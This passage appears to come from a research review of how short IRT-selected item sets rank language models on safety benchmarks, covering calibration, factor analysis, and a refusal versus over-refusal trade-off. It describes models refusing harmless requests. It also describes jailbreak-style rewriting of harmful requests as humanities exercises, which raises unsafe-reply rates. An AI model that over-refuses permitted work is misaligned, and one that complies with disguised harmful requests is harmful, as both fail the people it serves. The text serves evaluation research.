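The same effect appears on a larger scale in Anthropic Red Team, where 67 of the 77 models scored above 95 percent. Each of those 67 failed fewer than 50 of the 1,000 items, so any two of them disagree on fewer than 100 items, and this less than 10 percent of the benchmark decides their order. The deciding items may differ from pair to pair, but a fixed minority of the prompts still holds a large part of the information. A set of 51 items chosen because they split the models evenly ranked the held-out models as well as 51 adaptively chosen items did (0.91) and much better than 51 random ones (0.78).

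Spagliardi and colleagues consider IRT useful because it separates models whose scores are nearly equal. The 67 models have estimated abilities between 1.19 and 6.06, and two models that score 95.7 and 99.9 percent can be almost five units apart. Most of that distance comes from the scale, since converting the two scores to log-odds without an IRT model already gives 3.1 and 6.9. The two models have 43 failures and one failure, which is plenty to separate them. A model with five failures and a model with one also end up visibly apart on the ability scale, but if their failures don't overlap, the difference between five and one is only 1.6 standard deviations.

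### Why random items catch up on AIR-Bench and HarmBench

On AIR-Bench, the advantage of choosing items adaptively over sampling them at random disappears quickly as the number of items grows. With 38 items the adaptive test reached 0.94 and random items 0.93, and at around 50 items the two were level. Spagliardi and colleagues argue that few items are highly discriminating, so the adaptive test soon uses them up, while a growing random sample includes more of them by chance.

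The results don't fit well with the explanation that 38 special items hold the information needed to rank the models. If they did, random samples of 50 items would usually fail, because a random 50 of the 5,694 items averages only 0.33 items from any given set of 38, and about 72 percent of such samples include none. Yet random samples rank the models well, and they consist almost entirely of items outside the 38.

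A simpler explanation is that ordinary AIR-Bench items are moderately correlated with one another. If the average correlation between items is 0.16, six random items should correlate with ability at 0.73, and 38 random items at 0.94. Spagliardi and colleagues found 0.73 and 0.93. The curve for random items is therefore not evidence that a few powerful items cause the rise.

On HarmBench, the same calculation gives an average correlation between items of about 0.25. Models that comply with one of its harmful requests tend to comply with the others, so almost any selection of items ranks the models equally well. With 17 items, random selection did slightly better than the adaptive test, at 0.92 against 0.90. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that HarmBench is easy to compress because variance between models is low. If they mean that the models have similar scores, that should make it harder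 to compress, because a random sample is less likely to rank models correctly when their scores are close. On SafetyBench, where the calculation gives a correlation of only about 0.014, 68 random items reached 0.70.

Two versions of the random baseline provide a further check on the measured discriminations. In one, Spagliardi and colleagues ranked models by their pass rate on the random items. In the other, they ranked them by fitted ability, which gives more weight to items with high discrimination. If the discriminations are accurate and vary by a coefficient c, weighting the results this way should make a random test as informative as an unweighted one that is

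1 + c²

times as long. For AIR-Bench that is 1.85 times, so six weighted items should work like eleven unweighted ones and reach a correlation of about 0.82. They reached 0.74, against 0.73 without weights. On 78 WMDP items the weighted version did worse (0.80 against 0.86), as it did on 260 items from Anthropic Red Team (0.91 against 0.96).

Spagliardi and colleagues take the agreement on AIR-Bench as a sign that fitted ability is a coherent extension of the plain score. The agreement is also a sign that the fitted discriminations overstate how much the items differ, or that a single ability doesn't describe the models' behaviour well. Either way, the shares of 61 to 64 percent in the table's top rows are probably too high.

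### SafetyBench and the problem of small cohorts

SafetyBench is the most puzzling case. Spagliardi and colleagues report that IRT-based selection did well with very few items, reaching about 0.71 with 19 items, compared with about 0.46 for random selection. But the adaptive test was still at 0.70 with 68 items and reached only 0.82 with 3,000, while random selection passed 0.90 with about 556 items and reached 0.97 with 3,000. Chance errors shrink as a test gets longer, so an adaptive test that is still this far behind with 3,000 items must be biased.

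The small number of models is a plausible cause. Each split held out ten of the 29 models, leaving 19 to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of up to 11,435 items. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that researchers developed the standard IRT tools for human tests, which have many more test takers and far fewer items. Hofmann and colleagues calibrated the adaptive method on 102 models when they introduced it in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), as Wang, Yu and Zhang note in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026).

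With only 19 models, items can look highly discriminating by chance. Suppose that on each of 1,000 items, one randomly chosen model fails and the rest pass. On about 53 of those items, the model that fails will be the weakest of the 19. These items will seem to separate weak models from strong ones perfectly, so a method that selects for high discrimination will pick them first. With 67 calibration models, about 15 items would look this good by chance. Searching a larger set of items would turn up more of them.

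Spagliardi and colleagues limited the problem with a prior, a starting assumption that pulls extreme estimates towards ordinary values. This worked well enough for scoring, since the correlation was 0.97 when they estimated abilities from 3,000 random SafetyBench items with discriminations fitted the same way. The failure must therefore come mainly from the adaptive test's choice of items.

Poor estimates of discrimination are only part of the explanation, because DISCO doesn't use them and also did worse than random selection, with 0.91 at 3,000 items. A selection can also go wrong because it is too narrow. The full score counts every question equally, but a rule that favours one kind of item may over-represent a few topics or difficulty levels. Two methods that force variety did better than the adaptive test. One draws equally from four levels of difficulty (0.91), and the other picks items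 that represent clusters of similar ones (0.92). *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, warns more generally that items selected adaptively may no longer represent the full benchmark, so the scores may need correcting.

On WMDP, with the same 29 models, the adaptive test did slightly better than random selection, so a small cohort alone isn't enough to cause the failure on SafetyBench. SafetyBench also has nine times as many items as WMDP, which leaves more room for chance effects, and its seven areas may rank models differently. Until someone tests a larger cohort to show how much each cause contributes, SafetyBench is weak evidence for or against concentration. But the quarter of SafetyBench that the adaptive test chose ranked models worse than a random quarter did, so it can't be the part that holds the ranking information.

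The small number of models also weakens the WMDP result. Spagliardi and colleagues averaged over at least 70 random splits, but 29 models can form only two groups of ten with no overlap, so the splits reuse the same models. The difference between 0.90 and 0.86 might well disappear with another set of 29 models.

Even the coefficients of variation depend on the cohort. Estimation error spreads out the fitted values, which raises the coefficient. The prior lowers it by keeping the values of items with little evidence near the middle of the assumed range. It is unclear which effect is larger. The two benchmarks with 29 models have the highest coefficients of the six, at 0.97 and 0.93, which may partly reflect noise. AIR-Bench's 0.92 is more reliable because it comes from 82 models.

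### Eight benchmarks and 192 models

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues used a much larger cohort, collecting responses from up to 192 chat models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. Five of the benchmarks, including HarmBench, consist of harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful, Health-ORSC tests judgement about requests in a medical context, and TruthfulQA tests truthfulness. Most of the data therefore cover material that Spagliardi and colleagues did not test.

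The two studies use separate data, but the groups behind them are not entirely independent. The same research programme supported both groups, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues thank two of the other study's supervisors for feedback.

Removing unanswered items and zero-variance items, on which every model had the same result, left 5,067 items. Zero-variance items therefore made up less than 4 percent of these benchmarks, so they can't explain why the ranking information is concentrated. They are rare partly because the models are so varied, ranging from about one billion to about one trillion parameters.

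Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark. If that range covers the middle 95 percent of items and the distribution is log-normal, the coefficient of variation is about 0.64 and the top tenth of items hold about 46 percent of the information. This is in the middle of the range from the six benchmarks above. A statistical test rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, but a stricter criterion, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily, favored a statistical model with equal discrimination on seven of them. They attribute this to the size of the penalty, since the fuller statistical model adds hundreds of parameters for data from about 170 AI models.

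They also measured how reliable the discrimination estimates are for the most discriminating items. They split the models randomly into two halves, fitted each half separately, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and looked up their discrimination in the other. Without a prior, the items kept only 28 percent of their discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38 percent on HarmBench. With a prior, they kept 68 and 76 percent.

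Information falls faster than discrimination because it grows with the square of discrimination. Keeping 76 percent of the discrimination means keeping about 58 percent of the information, and keeping 28 percent means keeping about 8 percent. Fitted values therefore overstate concentration, by a factor of about two for the top items even with a prior, and by a factor of seven or more without one. Ramprasath's finding of strong concentration in two capability benchmarks is especially vulnerable to this problem.

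### What ten well-chosen items are worth

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested short versions of the benchmarks by calibrating the items on three quarters of the models and evaluating on the remaining quarter, over 20 random splits. They mainly measured the error in predicting a model's full score. For comparison, they drew 100 random sets of items for each test length and predicted full scores from them in the same way, so any difference in error must come from the choice of items.

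About ten adaptively chosen items predicted scores on HarmBench, OR-Bench-Hard and SORRY-Bench (another set of harmful requests) with 18 to 34 percent less error than ten random items. The adaptively chosen items made up between 1 and 3 percent of each benchmark, and the rankings they produced had correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full benchmark rankings.

If error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, an error reduction of 18 to 34 percent means that ten adaptive items were as accurate as about 15 to 23 random ones. Each adaptive item was therefore worth 1.5 to 2.3 random items. By the log-normal formula, if the top tenth of items holds 46 percent of the information, each of those items should be worth about 4.6 random ones. The actual advantage was less than half of that, even at ten items, where careful selection matters most.

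The advantage shrank as the tests grew. With 25 items, the adaptive test's error was 4 to 21 percent lower than the error with random items. With 50 items, random selection predicted scores at least as well as the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks. The adaptive rankings were still good, with correlations of at least 0.90 on seven of the eight.

Fixed tests gave mixed results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three 25-item tests, one for each ability they found behind the safety scores. The 75 items make up less than 2 percent of the suite.

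| Fixed 25-item test | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

By the rule for converting correlations into test lengths, one chosen item was as useful as about 2.7 random ones for ranking models by truthfulness, 1.8 for refusal strictness and 1.2 for contextual harm. The truthfulness test comes closest to showing concentration. For the other two abilities, 25 random items already recovered most of the ranking, and the choice of items mattered little.

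Careful selection remained useful in longer tests when the target was a combined score on all eight benchmarks. With 25 adaptively chosen items, the error was 22 percent lower than with 25 random ones, and random selection needed about 55 items to match it. The gap was wider for rankings, where 25 adaptively chosen items reached a correlation of 0.92 and random selection needed 75 to 100 items to do the same. A fixed test did better than random selection at lengths of 10 to 50 items, but worse at longer lengths.

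In both studies, chosen items do better than random ones at first, but the random ones then catch up or overtake them. One would expect this if most items are useful and some are two to four times as useful as the average. It doesn't suggest that a small core of items holds the ranking information.

### Two different results on HarmBench

HarmBench is the only benchmark in both studies, and their results on it seem to conflict. Spagliardi and colleagues found that choosing items adaptively was no better than choosing them at random, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that it clearly reduced the error.

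The studies' different measures probably don't fully explain their different results. The first study compares rankings and the second compares errors in predicted scores. A method could predict scores better without improving the ranking, for example by avoiding errors that affect all models equally. But the adaptive test apparently did improve the ranking in the second study, where ten adaptive items gave a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 across the three benchmarks. In the first study, nine random HarmBench items gave 0.88, and nine adaptive ones did no better. On that study's curve for random items, reaching 0.92 to 0.94 would take about 17 to 23 items, close to the 15 to 23 suggested by the second study's reduction in error.

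Better calibration is the most plausible reason. Spagliardi and colleagues estimated the properties of HarmBench items from 67 models, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had about twice as many. Even then, the latter group's estimates of discrimination were unstable until they added a suitable prior. They also drew their models from a later and broader selection, and an item's discrimination is easier to detect when the models vary more in their refusal behaviour.

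The items also differed. HarmBench's 400 requests include 200 standard ones, and the rest either come with a background passage or ask for copyrighted text. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept 296 items, of which 196 are standard requests, so the missing hundred or so are probably the copyright requests. Whether a model reproduces song lyrics may have little to do with whether it explains how to make a weapon. Including the copyright requests would therefore make a single estimate of safety less accurate and could cause errors in a method that relies on that estimate, whereas a random sample would include them in proportion.

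The two studies also recorded unsafe behaviour differently. HELM Safety's judges gave graded ratings, and Spagliardi and colleagues counted any reply below the top rating as unsafe, even if it was only slightly problematic. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the judge that HarmBench prescribes. Of their eight benchmarks, HarmBench was the only one where a version of IRT with a minimum chance of passing fitted better on one of their criteria. They suspect that a lenient judge is the reason. If a judge sometimes accepts unsafe replies, even very unsafe models can pass an item, so the evaluator learns less about them from it.

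Nobody has yet separated these causes. Rerunning both methods on the 296 shared items, with the larger cohort randomly cut to 77 models, would show how much of the difference is due to the number of models. Reporting both measures for each method would show how much is due to the choice of measure.

### Data for a direct test

Neither study removed the most informative items and ranked new models by the rest. That test is needed to show concentration, and it can be run on a full response matrix without collecting more responses. The AIR-Bench results come closest to this test, because the random samples consisted almost entirely of items outside any small chosen set.

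Researchers have recently released suitable data on safety benchmarks, but they have mostly studied other questions. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on up to 1,000 items from each of 56 benchmarks, 39 of them safety benchmarks, and published the results for every item. Their analysis uses a version of IRT in which all items have the same discrimination, so it could not have found concentration. Their data could still be used to test whether the top tenth of items in each benchmark ranks held-out models better than a random tenth, and whether the other nine tenths rank them worse than a random nine tenths. With only 53 models, though, estimates of discrimination would again need a strong prior.

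When few models are available, collecting more responses from each can reduce the noise. Desai and colleagues let models vary their output at random, so a single pass or fail partly reflects luck. Wang and colleagues instead collected 40 responses from each of nine models to every prompt in their tests, which include tests of refusing harmful requests and of refusing harmless ones. Forty responses provide 40 times as much information about a model's chance of passing as one does, but they provide no information about how other models would behave. Nine models are far too few to measure how sharply an item separates safe models from unsafe ones, and Wang and colleagues assumed that all items do so equally sharply.

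Ling and colleagues conclude from their survey that no single fraction of a benchmark is always enough. The number of items needed depends, among other things, on how small a difference between models the evaluator wants to detect. The safety results fit this conclusion. The shortest test that reached 0.90 ranged from six items on AIR-Bench to about 556 on SafetyBench, and its length was not clearly related to how much the items varied in discrimination.

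## Is there one safety ranking for a few items to determine?

Most of the short tests described so far were designed to recover one benchmark's ranking. Evaluators often run several safety benchmarks as a suite, which has a ranking only once someone combines the scores. If the benchmarks rank the models similarly, almost any way of combining the scores gives much the same ranking, and it makes sense to ask how few items can recover it. If the benchmarks disagree, the ranking depends on how much weight each one gets, so no set of items can determine it until someone chooses the weights.

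Capability suites come close to producing a single ranking of models, but safety suites don't seem to. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that every pair among twelve capability benchmarks correlates positively across 96 models, with an average correlation of 0.79.

### Three abilities behind eight benchmarks

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain the correlations among many scores. It treats each score as a weighted sum of the factors plus its own error. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to each of their eight benchmarks separately, which gave every AI model eight abilities. They then ran a factor analysis on these abilities for the 134 AI models with complete results.

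One factor explained 47 percent of the variance in abilities, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. They interpret the three as follows:

- Refusal strictness. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which puts harmful requests in unusual styles, are at one end. OR-Bench-Hard, where a model passes by answering harmless requests, is at the other. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench abilities correlate at 0.89, and their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard lie between −0.67 and −0.77.
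- Truthfulness. This factor rests on TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests, and is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (0.01).
- Contextual harm. This one rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65.

The conclusion that there are three factors is less certain than the conclusion that one is too few. A standard index of fit, which should exceed 0.95, was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. A comparison with random data supported three factors in one version and two in another. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted several abilities directly to the item results, adding a third improved predictions for held-out models about half as much as adding the second, and two abilities scored better than three on a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. They say they cannot cleanly decide between two and three.

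The factor names are also open to doubt, because the groups nearly match the methods used to score the replies. Language models judge the replies on all four benchmarks in the strictness group. The two contextual-harm benchmarks are the only ones in the suite that use simple text matching. The truthfulness pair uses a classifier and a measure of text similarity. Desai and colleagues found that, across their benchmarks, a shared score format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. When they distinguished only between benchmarks with a language-model judge and all others, a shared concept no longer predicted similar rankings. With only two benchmarks in a group, nobody can tell whether the factor comes from the content or the scoring.

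### A model that refuses everything

Three hypothetical models take HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. One refuses every request, one usually distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and one answers nearly every request. The combined score gives OR-Bench-Hard a weight of w and divides the rest between the other two benchmarks.

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Combined, w = 1/8 | Combined, w = 1/3 | Combined, w = 0.64 |
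|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 88 | 67 | 36 |
| Careful | 90 | 90 | 60 | 86 | 80 | 71 |
| Permissive | 50 | 50 | 95 | 56 | 65 | 79 |

The model that refuses everything comes first, second or last, depending on w, the weight on OR-Bench-Hard. These weights are all plausible. A plain average of the three benchmarks gives w = 1/3. Pooling all the items gives w = 0.64, because OR-Bench-Hard has 1,318 of the 2,052 items that remained after cleaning. A plain average of OR-Bench-Hard and seven tests of harmful requests gives w = 1/8. The refusing model leads whenever w is below 1/7, so an evaluator could move it into first place just by adding more benchmarks of harmful requests.

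A real benchmark has a similar weakness. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety benchmarks for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

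F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With π = 0.527 this is 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. Many agent benchmarks give no weight to how models handle harmless requests. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 24 of 40 benchmarks score safety alone, and only four use a joint measure or an explicit test of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

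### How strong is the trade-off?

Several studies have found that models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.84 between the two tendencies. Desai and colleagues found a strong inverse relation between scores on refusal and over-refusal benchmarks. They also predicted held-out results on pairs of benchmarks, using either one shared ability or a separate ability for each benchmark. Using separate abilities improved predictions most for pairs of one refusal and one over-refusal benchmark, about three times as much as for pairs of refusal benchmarks.

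Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open-weight models. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, refusing 0.8 percent of harmless prompts and replying harmfully to 0.2 percent of toxic ones, while Airavata-7B did badly on both, with rates of 41 and 12 percent.

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "safe." On most of the harmful-request benchmarks in the factor analysis, a model passes by refusing. Hasan and Biswas also counted a reply as safe if it helped without doing harm. *OR-Bench* (2024), which introduced the over-refusal prompts, calls refusal "a false binary" for this reason. Outliers also affect the correlation, which is −0.04 for the five models whose OR-Bench figures Hasan and Biswas list, but −0.60 without Airavata.

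Both results are also possible if models differ in two ways. Suppose a model computes a danger score for each request and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold t. The scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for harmless requests and on d for harmful ones. The refusal rates are then

harmful: Φ(d − t)  harmless: Φ(−t)

With d = 2 and t = 1, the model refuses 84 percent of harmful requests and 16 percent of harmless ones. Lowering t to 0 raises these rates to 98 and 50 percent. A model that separates the two kinds of request better, with d = 3 and t = 1.5, refuses 93 percent of harmful requests and 7 percent of harmless ones, so it does better than the first model on both. Models that differ mainly in t will show a strong trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. If they also differ a lot in d, some will be good at both and others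 bad at both, and the correlation will shrink or disappear.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal activity along directions linked to refusal. Stronger changes made the model refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless, and the gap between the two refusal rates was widest at intermediate strengths. The formula gives the same pattern as t falls, with the widest gap at t = d/2.

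For agents, the evidence of a trade-off is weak. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognizing harmless records on R-Judge and not completing harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. If two scores are unrelated, their correlation in a sample of n models has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.09 for 134. Chance could easily have produced the seven-model result, but not the correlations around −0.7 in the factor analysis. The median correlation between the agent benchmarks was only 0.22, and a comparison with random data did not support a common factor.

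Over-refusal tests don't all agree either. The over-refusal rates in *SSP-Bench* have a rank correlation of 0.78 with those on OR-Bench, but a weak negative correlation with those on XSTest, an older over-refusal test.

### Safety scores and general capability

A suite might still have one ranking if most of its benchmarks measured general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing* with 26 chat models. They extracted the first principal component of the models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks, which is the weighted sum of those scores that differs most across models. (Principal component analysis resembles factor analysis but has no separate error term for each benchmark, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains.) They used this component, which captured 71 percent of the variance, as a capability score.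 They then correlated it with the models' scores on each safety benchmark, where higher always meant safer.

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability or the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to. For other behaviours, the correlations ranged from weakly positive to strongly negative. The table lists some of these correlations alongside later results from Wang and colleagues, who measured capability with MMLU and GPQA. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals.

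| Behaviour tested | Study | Models | Rank correlation of safety with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | Ren and colleagues | 26 | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Ren and colleagues | 26 | 0.81 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, three attack methods | Ren and colleagues | 26 | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, three prompt templates | Wang and colleagues | 21, later 41 | 0.08, later 0.34 |
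| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | Wang and colleagues | 21, later 40 | −0.44, later −0.16 |
| Not echoing the user's preferred answer | Ren and colleagues | 26 | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks (WMDP) | Ren and colleagues | 26 | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Other recent studies also mostly find that more capable models aren't necessarily safer. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose dangerous tools, found a correlation of about 0.10 between its results and Chatbot Arena scores. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. In *FalseReject* (2025), GPT-4.5 and o1 answered fewer harmless requests than the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Among the 15 recent models in *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which covers applying human rights to people's actual circumstances, Claude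 Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability is negative. This agrees with *Safetywashing* on ethics but not entirely on bias, where *Safetywashing* found mostly weak correlations with capability. On the bias benchmark BBQ, the correlation depended heavily on the items, at 0.77 for questions with enough context to answer and −0.37 for ambiguous ones.

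The studies disagree most clearly on jailbreaks. They used different attacks, and Wang and colleagues tested later models. Developers may by then have put more effort into making their strongest models refuse. Weak models can also look safe on benchmarks such as AgentHarm, which count a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), the capability of eight phone-operating agents correlated at 0.91 with producing any relevant action at a risky moment, but only at 0.24 with choosing safely once they did.

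TruthfulQA tracks capability closely, so the truthfulness factor in the factor analysis may be partly general capability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could not check this because their suite had no capability benchmarks.

### Items that are uninformative or reversed

An item that discriminates sharply on one ability may reveal nothing about another. With two abilities, the chance of passing becomes

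P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + c)))

where c is a constant that makes the item easier or harder. Let θ₁ be refusal strictness and θ₂ truthfulness. An item with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0 gives up to 1.0 unit of information about strictness and none about truthfulness, so adding more such items would never rank models by truthfulness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw a milder version of this. A short test built for the truthfulness factor recovered the TruthfulQA ranking with a correlation of 0.73. When they spread the same number of items over all eight benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.60.

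Other items are informative but reversed. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted one ability to all the items, HarmBench items had an average loading (the strength and direction of their link to the ability) of 0.92, while OR-Bench-Hard items, which stricter models tend to fail, had −0.64. A test might have ten items with a = 1.5 and ten with a = −1.5, all with the same difficulty. A model one unit stricter than that difficulty is expected to pass 82 percent of the first ten and 18 percent of the second ten, and the percentages swap for a model one unit less strict. Both are expected to pass 10 of the 20, so a count of passes can't separate them. Yet Fisher information depends on a², so all 20 items would rank equally under a rule that selects items by their information. A search for faulty items that flags negative correlations, on the other hand, could flag sound over-refusal items.

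The same cancellation makes some combined scores hard to recover. From 25 adaptively chosen items, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recovered the average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with a rank correlation of 0.79. After they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, the correlation was 0.96. If the three scores have equal variances and an average correlation of r, the variance of their mean is proportional to

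(1 + 2r) / 3

Reversing OR-Bench-Hard changes r from −0.18 to 0.78, which quadruples the variance. The models are then twice as far apart, while the error from using only 25 items stays about the same. By the earlier rule for converting correlations into test lengths, this alone would raise the correlation from 0.79 to about 0.93. On the average of all eight benchmarks, reversing OR-Bench-Hard also raised the correlation for 25 random items from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any selection method achieved over random items.

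The unreversed average rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, which may be exactly what an evaluator wants, although Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call it incoherent. The reversed average measures only strictness, so a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. The correlation of 0.96 therefore shows that a few items can rank models by how readily they refuse. Ranking them by how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones takes more items and a decision about how much each kind of mistake should count.

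## Do adversarial and multilingual items change the pattern?

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that items are especially unlikely to be equally informative in safety suites, because these mix direct requests with adversarial prompts and multilingual questions. Their experiments don't test this, since they used only English prompts, even on the multilingual SafetyBench, and don't report results by type of attack.

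Two other studies look at individual items across languages, and each answers part of the question. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, fitted an IRT model to safety prompts in ten languages, but they didn't test whether a few of the prompts reproduce the ranking. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested short sets of items across languages, but with mathematics problems and exam questions. On attacks, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, report failure rates by model and by attack method, without an analysis of single items. (This is the benchmark that appeared as AHB in the factor analysis.)

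### How attacks could concentrate a ranking

An adversarial item is a harmful request designed to get past a model's refusals. Some attackers tune their prompts to one model, for example with a program that keeps changing a prompt until that model complies. Suppose an attacker tuned 20 of 100 prompts against model A, which fails 80 percent of them, while model B fails 20 percent. Both models fail 20 percent of the other 80 prompts. A's overall failure rate is then 32 percent and B's is 20 percent. The whole gap comes from the 20 tuned prompts and reflects which model the attacker tuned them against.

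Defences can have a similar effect. A model trained to recognize one style of attack may start to pass every prompt in that style, whatever the request. Results on those prompts then depend on one another, much as results on near-duplicates do. A suite with 1,000 prompts in five styles might provide little more than five independent measurements of how well a model recognizes disguised harmful requests.

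Random variation between runs and errors by the judges could also distort a ranking, particularly one that rests on few items.

### Direct and rewritten requests

Galisai and colleagues started from harmful requests in AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The language model DeepSeek V3.2 rewrote each request as five kinds of humanities exercise, such as a theological debate or the interpretation of an administrative text, while keeping the harmful goal. It wrote the prompts without targeting any particular model, although it was also one of the 31 models tested on them.

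The models gave unsafe replies to 3.8 percent of the direct requests and to an average of about 55 percent of the rewritten ones. The rate for rewritten requests ranged from 37 percent for those written as a stream-of-consciousness memoir to 65 percent for those written as theological debates.

This makes the items more informative. P(1 − P) is 0.037 when 3.8 percent of replies are unsafe and 0.247 when 55 percent are. If discrimination is equal, a rewritten prompt therefore gives nearly seven times as much information as a direct one about a typical model. Concentration on safety benchmarks was clearest where nearly all models score near the maximum. Harder prompts lower those scores, so in this respect adversarial items should make a ranking depend less on a few prompts.

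The order of the models may also change. Anthropic's models gave unsafe replies to 16.7 percent of the rewritten prompts, MiniMax's to 29.2 percent and Moonshot's to 74.1 percent. Subtracting the increases that Galisai and colleagues report gives rates of about 2.7, 0.3 and 1.6 percent for direct requests. Anthropic therefore had the lowest unsafe rate of the three on rewritten prompts but the highest on direct requests. On 300 direct requests, however, these rates would amount to about eight, one and five unsafe replies, so the order on direct requests could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence that rewriting the prompts changes the order, and better evidence that these companies can barely be ranked on direct requests.

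On the rewritten prompts, the models rank in much the same order across topics. The published rates for the 31 models give a rank correlation of 0.95 between prompts about manipulation and prompts about cyber offences. The correlation between manipulation and weapons of mass destruction is 0.86, and part of that difference must be noise, because each model answered only about 45 weapons prompts. But these rates pool all five methods. Galisai and colleagues don't give each model's rate under each method, so we can't tell from their results whether the model that best resists theological debates also best resists administrative texts.

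The factor analysis in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which covers a larger set of models, grouped AHB with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, whose requests are mostly direct. This is indirect evidence that models rank in broadly the same order on direct and rewritten requests, though the agreement could instead come from the benchmarks' shared use of language-model judges.

The rewritten prompts may also measure something besides strictness. Models' abilities on AHB correlate at −0.56 with their abilities on TruthfulQA, even though the strictness and truthfulness factors are almost unrelated. This is a guess, but models that can follow an elaborate literary exercise may tend to be both more truthful and more likely to complete the harmful task hidden inside it. Whatever the reason, adding rewritten prompts to a suite that contains TruthfulQA would cancel some of the differences between models.

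Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that about ten adaptive items clearly beat ten random ones on three benchmarks, but AHB is not one of them. So far there is no sign that disguising requests concentrates the ranking information in fewer prompts.

### Replies that change from run to run

A model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent the same items to the same models repeatedly and compared the scored results. The median model's results were inconsistent on 2.8 percent of the items in Do-Not-Answer, where a classifier scores the replies, and on 25 percent in TruthfulQA, where replies are scored by text similarity. The scoring rule presumably explains much of the difference, because a small change of wording can move a reply across the similarity threshold.

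If two runs disagree on a share d of the items, the variance of one result between runs is d/2 on average. The resulting standard error of a score on n items is

√(d / (2n))

For d = 0.25, this is 1.2 points on TruthfulQA's 817 items and 7.1 points on 25 items. For d = 0.028, it is 0.4 points on 802 Do-Not-Answer items and 2.4 points on 25. Instability in single results can therefore affect rankings more on a short test than on the full benchmark, where it largely averages out.

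Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast between single prompts and averages. They tested 16 commercial models at various settings for how randomly a model chooses its words, and collected ten replies to every prompt from each of the 61 combinations of model and setting. The prompts that got unsafe replies were only moderately consistent across settings of the same model, but the model's overall failure rate changed by at most 2.5 points.

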